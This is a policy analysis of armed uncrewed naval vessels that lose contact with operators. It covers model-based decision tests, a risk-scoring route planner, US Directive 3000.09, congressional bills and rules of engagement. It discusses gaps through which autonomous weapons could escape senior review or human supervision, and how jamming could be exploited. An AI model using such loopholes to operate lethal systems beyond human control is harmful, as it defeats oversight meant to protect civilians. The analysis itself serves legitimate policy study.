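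The models had the most trouble with small things. Their descriptions scored in the bottom quarter 64 percent of the time for diver flags and 30 percent of the time for people overboard, but only 1 percent of the time for fires. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

A more basic problem is that the models needed an internet connection. If a model doesn't answer, the boat holds position, so a boat that had lost its link would always hold position, which was acceptable in 45 percent of scenes. Christensen and colleagues propose testing smaller models that could run aboard, which a naval vessel would need. They also point out that stopping to wait for a human is sometimes impossible or adds to the danger.

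The route planner that Gezer and colleagues published in 2026 spreads random points over the chart, joins them into possible routes and scores each leg for danger, without using a vision-language model. The scores come from a Bayesian network, a web of linked probabilities. It uses depth, weather, distance to shore and the movements of other ships to estimate how likely a collision or grounding is and how bad it would be.

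Each level of harm has a weight: 0 for negligible, then 4, 16, 64 for critical and 256 for catastrophic. The score for a collision, *r*, is the sum of each probability multiplied by its weight, divided by 256. Grounding gets a score in the same way, and the planner combines them as

1 − (1 − r_collision)(1 − r_grounding).

Suppose a leg carries a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic collision, a 10 percent chance of a critical collision and a 20 percent chance of a critical grounding. The collision score is 0.075, the grounding score is 0.05, and the combined score is 0.12. The planner accepts this leg because the limit in the test was 0.15. If the chance of a catastrophic collision doubles to 10 percent, the combined score rises to 0.17, and the planner rejects the leg however much distance it would save.

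Gezer and colleagues set the network's weights by judgement and didn't calibrate it to accident data. Any captain would reject its probabilities if they were real odds, but they can only rank one route against another, so the limit of 0.15 has no meaning outside the model.

The test simulated a ship modelled on a 36-metre research vessel entering the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway. The ship moved at 3 metres a second and needed a new plan every 50 metres, or 16.7 seconds. Each risk calculation took 0.19 milliseconds, which allowed enough calculations per plan, about 88,000.

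The planner doesn't account for the COLREGs, though, and may pass another ship on the forbidden side if it estimates that the risk there is low. It also penalises sharp turns, while Rule 8 calls for turns large enough for other ships to notice easily. And it assumes that other ships hold their course and speed, even though a give-way vessel is supposed to change one or both. A naval version would need the collision rules as firm limits on the routes it considers.

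Neither study covers a loss of contact that lasts for days. Christensen and colleagues' boat makes one choice and waits for a person to take over, and Gezer and colleagues' ship is on its way into port. A vessel alone for a week also has to plan where it will be the next night, with less fuel, dirtier cameras and a weather forecast that gets older every day. If it can't receive a new forecast, it has to allow for a gale that its old forecast doesn't show. In practice, that means staying much farther from the coast than a crewed ship would.

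## What US weapons policy requires when contact is lost

Any vessel that has lost contact has to keep out of other ships' way, and an armed one is also subject to US policy on autonomous weapons. The main document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which governs how much of the decision to use force the US military may leave to a machine. The department issued the first version in 2012 and the latest public version in 2023.

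In June 2026, President Trump ordered another rewrite, due by early September. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to current policy.

### Who selects the target

Both versions sort weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. In the 2023 version, a particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a general type of target doesn't. A vessel's weapons are semi-autonomous if an operator orders it to attack the three frigates that left a certain harbour on Monday, but autonomous if the order is to attack any frigate of that type.

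A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, choose when to fire, and guide a missile to the target on its own. Because semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons are both so heavily automated, people disagree about where to draw the line between them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

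### The sentence that disappeared

The 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 required that if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. Without such a rule, a designer could have the software take over target selection whenever the link dropped, and an enemy could then turn a remotely operated gunboat into an autonomous weapon by jamming the link.

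The rule let a vessel attack targets that an operator had selected before contact was lost, with no time limit. It applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so the vessels with the most freedom to choose their targets had no specific rule for lost contact.

The 2023 version doesn't contain this sentence. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision added clarifications but no major new limits. Their assessment doesn't establish whether the revision also removed an old limit.

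Removing the sentence in 2023 probably changed less than it seems to. In the 2012 version, the sentence was part of a list of weapons that could skip a review by senior officials. A semi-autonomous weapon that broke the rule fell outside the list, but the officials could still approve it. Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip the review only if its designers intend no mode in which it works as an autonomous one. A mode that starts when the link fails would count. Under both versions, a vessel meant to start choosing its own targets when it loses contact needs senior approval. A strict reader could argue that "must be designed" in the 2012 text allowed no exceptions, although the same text provides a route for approving weapons outside the list.

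The bigger change concerns accidents, such as a software fault that makes a gun start choosing targets when the link drops. The 2023 test for skipping the review covers only intended modes, so it misses this one. The 2012 rule specifically required designers to prevent this behaviour, whereas the 2023 text relies on a general duty to minimise failures. A good engineer would prevent it either way, but a specific rule is harder to overlook.

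### What still covers a silent vessel

The most useful of the remaining provisions limits engagements in time and space. The 2023 version requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time frame and area its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. A vessel without a link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

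The newer text is stricter on this point. The 2012 version limited only the duration of an engagement, and it allowed a weapon that exceeded the limit to "seek" an operator's input rather than obtain it. A vessel could arguably comply by transmitting a request that nobody received.

But the directive sets no maximum time. The limit only has to match the commander's intention, so ten minutes and five days both comply. The directive also doesn't define "engagement". If the word means a single attack, the provision covers the minutes between launch and impact and matters little for a week's patrol. If it means the whole period in which the vessel may attack, the provision works like an expiry time on the vessel's permission to attack. The second reading suits a ship that carries live weapons for weeks, but a navy that wanted more freedom could defend the first.

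The general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures also covers lost contact, because a failure is any loss of intended function and its listed causes include jamming and "communications degradation". In 2023 the Department of Defense added that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not getting the risk as low as possible by "never engaging targets".

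The directive therefore doesn't require a vessel to suspend its weapons as soon as it loses contact. The ten-minute cutoff in the earlier specification is stricter than US policy. The qualification is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless even though it is safe. But nobody has defined "acceptable". Suppose 30 vessels each spend 20 days a year out of contact with live weapons, and the chance of an unintended attack is 1 in 10,000 per vessel per day. The fleet then has about a 6 percent chance of at least one such attack every year, and the directive gives no way to tell whether that is acceptable.

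The definition of an unintended engagement also has a gap when contact is lost for a long time. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Suppose an operator selects an enemy frigate on Monday, the link fails on Tuesday, the two countries agree to a ceasefire on Wednesday, and the vessel sinks the frigate on Thursday. Read literally, the definition makes this an intended engagement, because the operator intended the frigate as a target when last in contact. It makes more sense to go by what the commander would want at the moment of firing, but the commander has no way to tell the vessel. An expiry time would at least limit how old the intention can be.

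Other provisions assume a working link. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. On a vessel that has lost contact, only its own software or hardware can do this.

### Senior review, and how to avoid it

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

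These officials check, among other things, that:

- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force;
- the weapon keeps to its limits of time and area;
- the tests cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The last of these is a poor safeguard for a vessel in mid-ocean, because nobody can send it new software until contact returns.

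An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. A vessel approved to operate for an hour without contact beside a destroyer would probably need another review before it spent five days alone under heavy jamming. The directive doesn't list time out of contact as a reason for a new review, though, so the navy would have to recognize for itself that a longer loss of contact can require one.

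The Navy's new way of buying ships may also weaken the first review. The 2023 version requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. Companies now build medium vessels before they win a production contract. If a company also developed the weapon system on its own, the officials might not see it until the second review, when changing the hardware is expensive.

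Outsiders can't check whether a given vessel has been through the review process. A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department cannot comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012, a waiver could not remove the legal review requirement. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews. The limits on time and area also remain in place under a waiver. The vessel must still stop when its time runs out, though three senior officials no longer have to verify that it will.

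Congress has since required the Pentagon to report these waivers. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, gives the secretary of defense 30 days to notify the defence committees of a waiver, including its rationale, the weapon it covers and its expected duration. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces this one. It doesn't delay the weapon, so a vessel like Sea Hunter could finish most of a 35-day voyage before the committees learned of the waiver.

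### Is a weapon supervised if nobody can reach it?

Some autonomous weapons can skip the senior review without a waiver. For uncrewed vessels, the most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend the vessel against materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles or drones. The 2012 version had a similar exemption, but only for defending crewed ships and installations. Under the 2023 version, a supervised weapon defending a crewed ship must be for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, but this condition doesn't apply to uncrewed vessels.

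A weapon is operator-supervised if its design lets operators step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. They can't do this when the link fails. A designer could argue that a weapon with a stop button ashore remains operator-supervised even while the button doesn't work, because the definition concerns how the weapon is designed.

The rest of the definition makes that argument hard to sustain. The 2023 version requires that operators be able to intervene even when the weapon system fails, and it lists communications degradation as a cause of failure. If jamming makes the weapon impossible to stop, the design doesn't meet that requirement. The department also defines failure as a loss of intended function, and supervision is one of the weapon's intended functions. This weakens the designer's remaining argument that a broken link isn't a failure of the weapon itself.

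The safest way to keep the exemption is to switch off the automatic defence when supervision ends. This has to happen fast, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 25 kilometres in 83 seconds. In the earlier five-state model, the vessel spends five minutes trying its links before it treats contact as lost, and it could fire its guns in several unsupervised engagements in that time. The cutoff for automatic fire should therefore depend on the last few heartbeats and use a much shorter timer than the one that sends the ship home.

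Switching off the guns also lets an enemy jam the vessel and then attack it while it is undefended. A navy that won't accept this can ask the senior officials to approve a weapon that keeps defending the vessel without supervision. That seems the honest course, because a navy that expects jamming expects the weapon to work unsupervised, and it shouldn't rely on an exemption for supervised weapons. The exemption only removes the need for the review, and the rules of engagement determine when the vessel may defend itself.

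### Three vessels

Three hypothetical ships, none of which has a waiver, illustrate how much depends on the orders and equipment a vessel has when its link fails.

| Vessel | Kind of weapon | Senior review | After contact fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed sensor ship | None | No | The directive doesn't apply |
| Missile ship with orders to sink one named frigate | Semi-autonomous | No | It may attack that frigate, within the intended time and area |
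| Missile ship with orders to sink any enemy warship in a set area | Autonomous | Before development and before fielding | It may attack ships it selects itself, if the approval covers this and the time hasn't run out |

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't restrict whether the sensor ship pauses, continues or returns. This exclusion isn't new, but CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, explains that the revision made it clearer by specifying "armed platforms". The sensor ship can still matter a great deal to the use of force if its software picks out targets for another ship's missiles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would bring such a ship, or at least its software, under the policy.

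The directive also excludes mines, so it is unclear how it applies to an uncrewed submarine such as Orca when mines are its only weapons. The directive may have no weapon to regulate in that case. The Navy could then perhaps send the submarine, without a senior review, to lay a minefield after days out of contact, even though a mine can later sink a ship that no one selected as a target. The older Hague rules on mines are more relevant to this case than the directive.

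An uncrewed ship with one named target may still not count as semi-autonomous if it loses contact for days. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the way people use them makes it likely that the missile's sensor will find only the targets an operator selected. A missile can meet that condition on a short flight because the target doesn't have time to go far. In ten minutes, a frigate at 20 knots can move 3.3 nautical miles, which leaves an area of about 35 square nautical miles where it could be. In three days it can move 1,440 nautical miles, and the area grows to about 6.5 million square nautical miles, where the uncrewed ship is more likely to find other vessels too.

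By then the software has to recognise one ship among hundreds. The operator has still selected the target if the software requires a very close match with the frigate's appearance and radio signals. But if it accepts any ship of about the right length, the software is in effect choosing the target from a class of ships, which makes the vessel an autonomous weapon. An engineer sets how close the match must be, and the senior officials may never see that setting because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from their review. The department has to document why a weapon is exempt, and for this vessel it should record the matching threshold and how long the search may last.

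The directive permits ships that choose their own targets, the kind most people worry about. As War on the Rocks points out, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. If the officials approve the design and a commander orders a five-day hunt in a defined area, a ship that loses contact on the first day may keep sinking warships until the fifth. Restoring the 2012 sentence word for word wouldn't change this, because that sentence never applied to autonomous weapons.

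### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive. It also requires a review every year after that. CSIS describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. That slightly overstates the change, since the 2012 version already had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years, though a yearly review is much more demanding.

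The update has to follow the memorandum's general policy, and two parts of that policy conflict when a vessel loses its link. One part requires military AI to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either with a vessel that is out of contact. The same paragraph requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. If a vessel suspends its weapons when it is jammed, an adversary can disable them by jamming it. A satellite company could also disable or degrade a vessel that depends on its service, if the company can switch that service off.

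A lawyer could reconcile the two by arguing that the vessel's link-loss rules are a form of control, because people wrote them and chose when the weapons would stop. That is probably the best reading, but it works only if the rules are strict enough to replace the missing operator. The memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could lead the drafters to write looser rules.

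There is little public information about what happened next. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants its planned drone command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The article doesn't mention a new directive, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because the department may have finished an update without publishing it. If so, the designers of these vessels may be working to rules that outsiders can't read.

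A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona sent the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, six questions about the update. Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in host countries, and whether the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons that pass through their territory. He also asked whether adversaries plan to use incidents with such weapons to make the United States lose its foreign bases, and warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such an incident. Jamming a vessel whose link-loss behaviour is known and dangerous would be one of the easier ways to do this, though he did not mention lost contact in any of the six questions.

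Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published about a week after the letter, reported that the senator had not heard back. A defence official told the outlet that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that needs no further action by an operator and then explains how to get one approved.

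### What Congress might change

The bill that deals most directly with lost contact is Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June. It would put the 2012 rule into law and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, so a ship that chooses its own targets would have to stop doing so when its link failed.

Schiff's bill would bar a weapon that has lost contact with its operators from engaging any individual target, specific group, or general class or type of target that an operator had not selected beforehand. A navy lawyer could argue that an operator may therefore select a whole class before departure, such as all enemy frigates, and leave the vessel to find them without contact. If Schiff wants to prevent that, the bill should require operators to select individual ships or specific groups.

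Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* calls for fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control when an enemy jams or deceives an autonomous system. A sailor on a crewed ship can take over the gun, but jamming makes manual control of an uncrewed vessel impossible, so the requirement can't work there as written. The bill allows for this by adding "when appropriate given system design", but that means the vessels most exposed to jamming may not have to comply.

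The bill's testing provisions are more useful. Before the military fields a weapon that can select and engage targets unsupervised, an independent team would have to attack it under realistic conditions, including jamming and disrupted communications. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would then have to certify it. The bill would also create a repository for incidents and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting.

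Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons, including some of these ideas, into its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The rules would make the senior review a legal requirement, set criteria for testing and create the incident repository. Their wording largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and also draws on Kelly's. The testing duties would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, so it is doubtful that its staff would have time to test how a vessel behaves during a week without contact.

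According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the committee voted 18 to 9 to send its draft to the full Senate, and Kelly's amendment would in effect override a looser directive if it became law. The House committee's version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. Its main addition would extend the directive to AI that helps plan missions and develop targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would reach final passage.

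A separate House bill from July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The "or" could mean that approval alone is enough. If so, and if a commander can give that approval before departure, a five-day hunt by a vessel without contact could still be legal.

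### Whether judgement can be given in advance

Critics of the current policy want a person involved closer to the moment of attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail, but argues that the technical weaknesses of current AI are most dangerous in those same conditions. It argues that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI supplier Anthropic, as saying that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. But he also said that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, and a vessel's targeting software needn't use a frontier model.

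Defenders reply that people exercise their judgement before they launch a weapon. An article in War on the Rocks makes this case and objects to the phrase human "in the loop" because it implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. For example, nobody supervises a torpedo for its whole run. The article adds that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as the United States prepares for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. This argument is strong if the alternative is a fleet that an enemy can disarm with jammers.

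Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, takes a position between the two. He told NOTUS that the directive can adapt to new technology and that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but he also said Congress could help by writing the central role of human judgement into law.

The torpedo comparison is sound for weapons that run for minutes, but it gets weaker as the silence gets longer and the orders go out of date. A fairly small change to the directive could therefore give both sides much of what they want. It would require the senior officials to approve a maximum period of silence for each autonomous weapon, after which the weapon may not start a new attack. Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vessels would need the same kind of limit, set by the service that operates them. This wouldn't ban any weapon, and a navy at war could ask for several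 days, but a named official would have to defend the number. The change would still permit killing on old information, so critics who want a person to approve every lethal attack would find it too weak. Their rule, however, would leave any vessel the enemy jammed unable to make lethal attacks.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United Kingdom's rules of November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", while the American directive requires appropriate human judgement. A commander can exercise judgement once, before the ship leaves port, but oversight normally continues during the operation, so an attack by a vessel on its fifth day without contact would be harder to justify under the British rules. The difference may be small in practice, because "appropriate" is open to interpretation in both policies and the wider British doctrine refers to human involvement that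 suits the context.

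## Rules of engagement and self-defence without a crew

Directive 3000.09 governs which weapons the US military may build and field. Whether a vessel may fire on a particular boat depends on its rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and how it may use force. Navies wrote these rules for captains and left much to the captain's judgement.

### How the rules reach a ship

American forces abroad start from the standing rules of engagement in CJCSI 3121.01B, an instruction from June 2005. It is apparently still in force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, lists it as the current version, and *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), an article from March, still treats it as the main reference. Many of its pages are secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy after a freedom of information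 request.

Commanders use "supplemental measures" to adapt the standing rules to a mission. Some cover actions that need the defense secretary's approval, and others let commanders limit the use of force. The American approach is permissive, so where no measure applies, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic to carry out the mission.

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists numbered rules that any country can choose from without revealing its own secret ones. If the rules for a mission don't mention an action, commanders must assume they may take it only in self-defence.

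The restrictive approach is the only practical one for software, because an engineer can program a list of permitted actions but not "any lawful tactic". An American uncrewed vessel would therefore operate under narrower rules than a crewed ship beside it, even if both had the same orders.

A commander requests a change to the rules of engagement by message, a superior authorises or denies it, and a further message puts any authorised change into effect. In the handbook's example, a commander enforcing sanctions asks for permission to use force against ships that interfere and to enter a neighbouring country's waters. The superior grants the first request but refuses the second because diplomatic efforts are still under way. Each message lists every rule in force, so a vessel that has missed several messages needs only the latest one.

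A vessel without a link can't request anything, and it can't use rules that a commander has "retained", which stay inactive until the named commander activates them. Disabling fire, which is meant to stop a boat without sinking it, is a retained rule in the handbook's example. While contact is lost, the vessel should treat any action that needs a retained rule as prohibited.

The authorising message in the example also contradicts itself. It first says that rule 20C is approved, but the list further down says 20D, which is the rule that was requested. Both rules allow deadly force, one to accomplish the mission and the other to counter interference with it. A watch officer would spot the mistake and call to check, but software has to reject the message. If the link then fails, the vessel has to keep using the old rules.

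Crews pick up a good deal that isn't in any message. In March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "No stupid rules of engagement" for the operation against Iran. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that the admiral commanding US forces in the Middle East later reminded commanders of that duty in writing. Both statements may affect how readily a sailor shoots, but neither changes anything aboard an uncrewed vessel until someone edits its specification. Whether that is an advantage or a drawback depends on whether the statement ought to influence decisions to fire.

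### Hostile act and hostile intent

Self-defence needs no supplemental measure. Under the US standing rules, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated. It includes force that directly impedes the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

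Two conditions limit the response:

- **Necessity** exists once there is a hostile act or hostile intent, and lasts only as long as either continues.
- **Proportionality** allows enough force to respond decisively, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is required.

If there is time, the commander should also warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

Software can recognise many hostile acts, such as a shell landing nearby. Hostile intent is harder to recognise because it concerns what somebody is about to do. The maritime part of the US rules says, "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". The examples that follow are redacted.

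Cole and colleagues' own examples include aiming weapons, closing to within weapon range, pointing targeting radar at a ship, and failing to respond to warnings. An engineer could write a test for each of these, but they also say in the handbook that no checklist is conclusive.

Its lists include using fire-control radar both as a sign of hostile intent and as a way for a ship to find out whether another ship has hostile intent. Two uncrewed vessels that followed both lists literally could test each other with radar and each conclude that the other was about to attack. Failing to answer questions on the radio is another sign of hostile intent, so an uncrewed vessel should at least carry recorded replies that give its nationality and number.

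The standing rules include guidance for a captain who has to protect American citizens or their property in an emergency when communications are impaired. This makes sense because the captain can see what is happening when headquarters can't, so it is a poor precedent for giving more freedom to a vessel with no captain aboard.

### The boat that keeps coming

Suppose an uncrewed vessel has been out of contact for two days in peacetime and is holding position 40 nautical miles off a foreign coast. Its weapons still work. Its radar detects a small boat 3 miles away, heading straight for it at 30 knots. The boat may belong to a fisherman, a boarding party or an attacker, and it will arrive in six minutes.

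The steps below follow the handbook's order, from asking questions to using force. The distances are invented, and the times are based on the vessel staying where it is.

| Distance (nautical miles) | Time left | Step | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 min | Ask by radio who the boat is and what it wants | Does anyone aboard have a radio, or speak the language? |
| 2 | 4 min | Warn by radio, siren and light | Did they hear it and understand it? |
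| 1.5 | 3 min | Change course | Is the boat following, or going the same way? |
| 1 | 2 min | Fire warning shots | Will they see the splash, and is anyone else in the way? |
| 0.5 | 1 min | Fire to disable | Can the gun hit the engine without hitting people? |
| 0.1 | 12 s | Fire to destroy | Is this an attack? |

Changing course is the most useful step because it has almost no drawbacks and helps test what the approaching boat is doing. If the vessel turns directly away at 12 knots, the closing speed drops to 18 knots and the time until the boat reaches it rises from three minutes to five. But a curious fisherman may also follow, so following doesn't prove hostile intent.

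Disabling fire makes sense against a freighter, whose rudder and engine are far from most of the crew. On a seven-metre boat, however, the person steering often sits within arm's reach of the outboard motor. A gun on a rolling deck is unlikely to hit the motor and reliably miss the person, so the software should treat disabling fire against a small boat as deadly force.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the warnings help. Suppose 20 percent of fishing boats ignore warnings and 5 percent follow the vessel when it turns, while 95 percent of boarding parties and attackers ignore warnings and 90 percent follow. If the two behaviours are independent, 1 percent of fishing boats and about 86 percent of boarding parties and attackers would do both.

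| | Fishing or curious | Boarding party | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, per 1,000 approaching boats | 979 | 20 | 1 |
| Still coming after the turn | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Eve of a war, per 1,000 approaching boats | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Still coming after the turn | 8 | 86 | 86 |

In peacetime, about 3 percent of the boats still approaching are attackers and more than a third are harmless. On the eve of a war, nearly half are attackers and about 4 percent are harmless. The boats behave in exactly the same way in both cases, but more attackers are present on the eve of a war. People ashore may know this, but a vessel out of contact for two days doesn't have that information.

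Louder warnings and better tests of whether a boat is following the vessel won't distinguish the boarding party from the attacker, since both ignore warnings and follow. Cameras would help somewhat, because software might recognise nets or a rifle, which a crew would also look for. They wouldn't help much if the attacker brought nets.

### Whether an empty ship may defend itself

If a boat full of explosives reaches an uncrewed ship, the navy loses the ship, but no sailors are killed. Lawyers disagree about how much force the navy can justify using to protect a ship with no one aboard.

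The US rules appear to apply whether or not anyone is aboard. They define a hostile act to include attacks on US forces and on designated property. Under the rules, it is also a hostile act for foreign forces to use force to disrupt the American recovery of vital government property at sea, and US forces will counter it with proportionate measures. It would be odd if a navy could use force to recover wreckage but not to protect a working ship.

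Older work by two British lawyers supports this view. Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that a state may protect its ships and aircraft on the high seas from imminent danger or actual attack. Ian Brownlie wrote in 1963 that vessels on the open sea may repel an attack with force proportionate to the threat. Neither made an exception for ships without crews, though they had little reason to consider such ships at the time.

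The Sanremo handbook's glossary defines self-defence as covering forces, personnel or property, but its model rules treat protecting property as self-defence only when losing the property would endanger people. When no life is at stake, a separate group of rules applies, and the country has to choose whether to forbid force, allow only non-deadly force, or allow deadly force. Cole and colleagues note that countries agree on using deadly force against an imminent threat to life but differ widely on the rest.

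Most of the recent argument is about what a government may do after one of its drones is attacked. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, notes that legal scholarship on naval drones is limited, and the leading case involves an aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone that cost about $176 million. President Trump called off retaliatory strikes, reportedly out of concern about collateral damage.

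Under the UN Charter, a country may use force in self-defence after an "armed attack". In 1986 the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. The United States has never accepted the distinction, and in January 2020 it told the UN Security Council that shooting down the drone had been an armed attack. William Taft, a former State Department legal adviser, had earlier defended the American view by arguing that if countries must put up with small attacks until they add up to a large one, they will probably respond with more force in the end.

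Other lawyers doubted that the shooting of the drone justified self-defence. Ashley Deeks and Scott Anderson thought most observers would allow only responses short of military force, and that the claim of self-defence was weaker because the shooting could not have killed anyone. Michael Schmitt thought the shooting was clearly a use of force, but was unsure that it was an armed attack except on the American reading. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* argues that the court's judgments reject the idea that every unlawful use of force is an armed attack. It also notes that an enemy can now reduce a country's fighting power without risking a single death.

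These objections apply strongly to bombing a country over a lost drone, but much less to stopping an attack on the drone while it is happening. A ship that shoots at an incoming explosive boat isn't retaliating, and the fight ends when the boat stops. An uncrewed warship probably has a lawful claim to that kind of protection.

It is harder to decide how much force the vessel may use. Proportionality in self-defence depends on what is needed to stop the attack, and doesn't weigh the attacker's life against the price of the ship. Read literally, the American rule would let an uncrewed vessel kill the people in a boat if nothing else would stop them. In peacetime that is a bad rule for a machine, even if it is lawful. In the example above, a vessel that fired on every boat that kept approaching would fire on ten harmless boats for each attacker.

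A navy can adopt a stricter rule without giving up its legal position, because rules of engagement may always be tighter than the law. It could forbid a vessel that has lost contact to use deadly force only to save itself. The strongest case for an exception is when losing the vessel would endanger people, for example if it carries missiles that a boarding party could take, or is protecting a crewed ship. But in both cases the vessel would still have to judge whether an approaching boat is hostile, and it can't do that more reliably just because more is at stake.

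Baker (2025), of the Center for Global Security Research, thinks the poor fit between uncrewed vessels and maritime law may contribute to unpredictable escalation in confrontations short of war. A clear rule against firing on small boats would remove one route to escalation, though it might encourage more people to try boarding the vessels.

### When the vessel gets it wrong

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had relied on reports from the ship's computerised defence system and believed they were firing at a military aircraft. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys uses the case to ask who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon made a similar mistake.

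American rules are fairly forgiving to the person who decides, because US forces assess hostile intent on the facts they know at the time. The Department of Defense likewise said, when it announced a 2023 update to its law of war manual, that commanders may act on good-faith assessments of the available information.

International law is stricter with the country. Leys explains that the International Court of Justice treats necessity as a strict and objective requirement, so force used in response to an attack that never happened wasn't necessary, however reasonable the mistake. If the vessel mistakes a fisherman for an attacker and kills him, the government may be responsible even if the vessel's operators did nothing wrong.

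The government also has to prove that an attack occurred. Leys points out that this may be almost impossible for expendable weapons that are out of contact, because a weapon that dives into its target destroys its own records. A ship that survives can keep its recordings, which may be better evidence than a frightened sailor's memory, but they are lost if the ship fires and then sinks. An armed uncrewed vessel should therefore carry a recorder that floats free, in addition to sending its log when contact returns.

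A country that is found out may prefer to blame a malfunction. Leys sees some value in this, because it lets both governments back down, and notes that Trump blamed the loss of the Global Hawk on a "loose and stupid" Iranian officer. Another option, proposed by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, is for a country to pay for the harm its autonomous weapons do without having to admit moral blame. That would help the fisherman's family, but it would be less useful in a crisis if the other navy shot back before compensation was offered.

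### Duties that outlast the link

In an armed conflict, a vessel may attack enemy warships without waiting for a hostile act if its orders allow this. But its commander's duties under the law of war still apply when the link fails. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* restates that law. Legal and naval experts prepared it between 1988 and 1994, mostly with crewed warships in mind.

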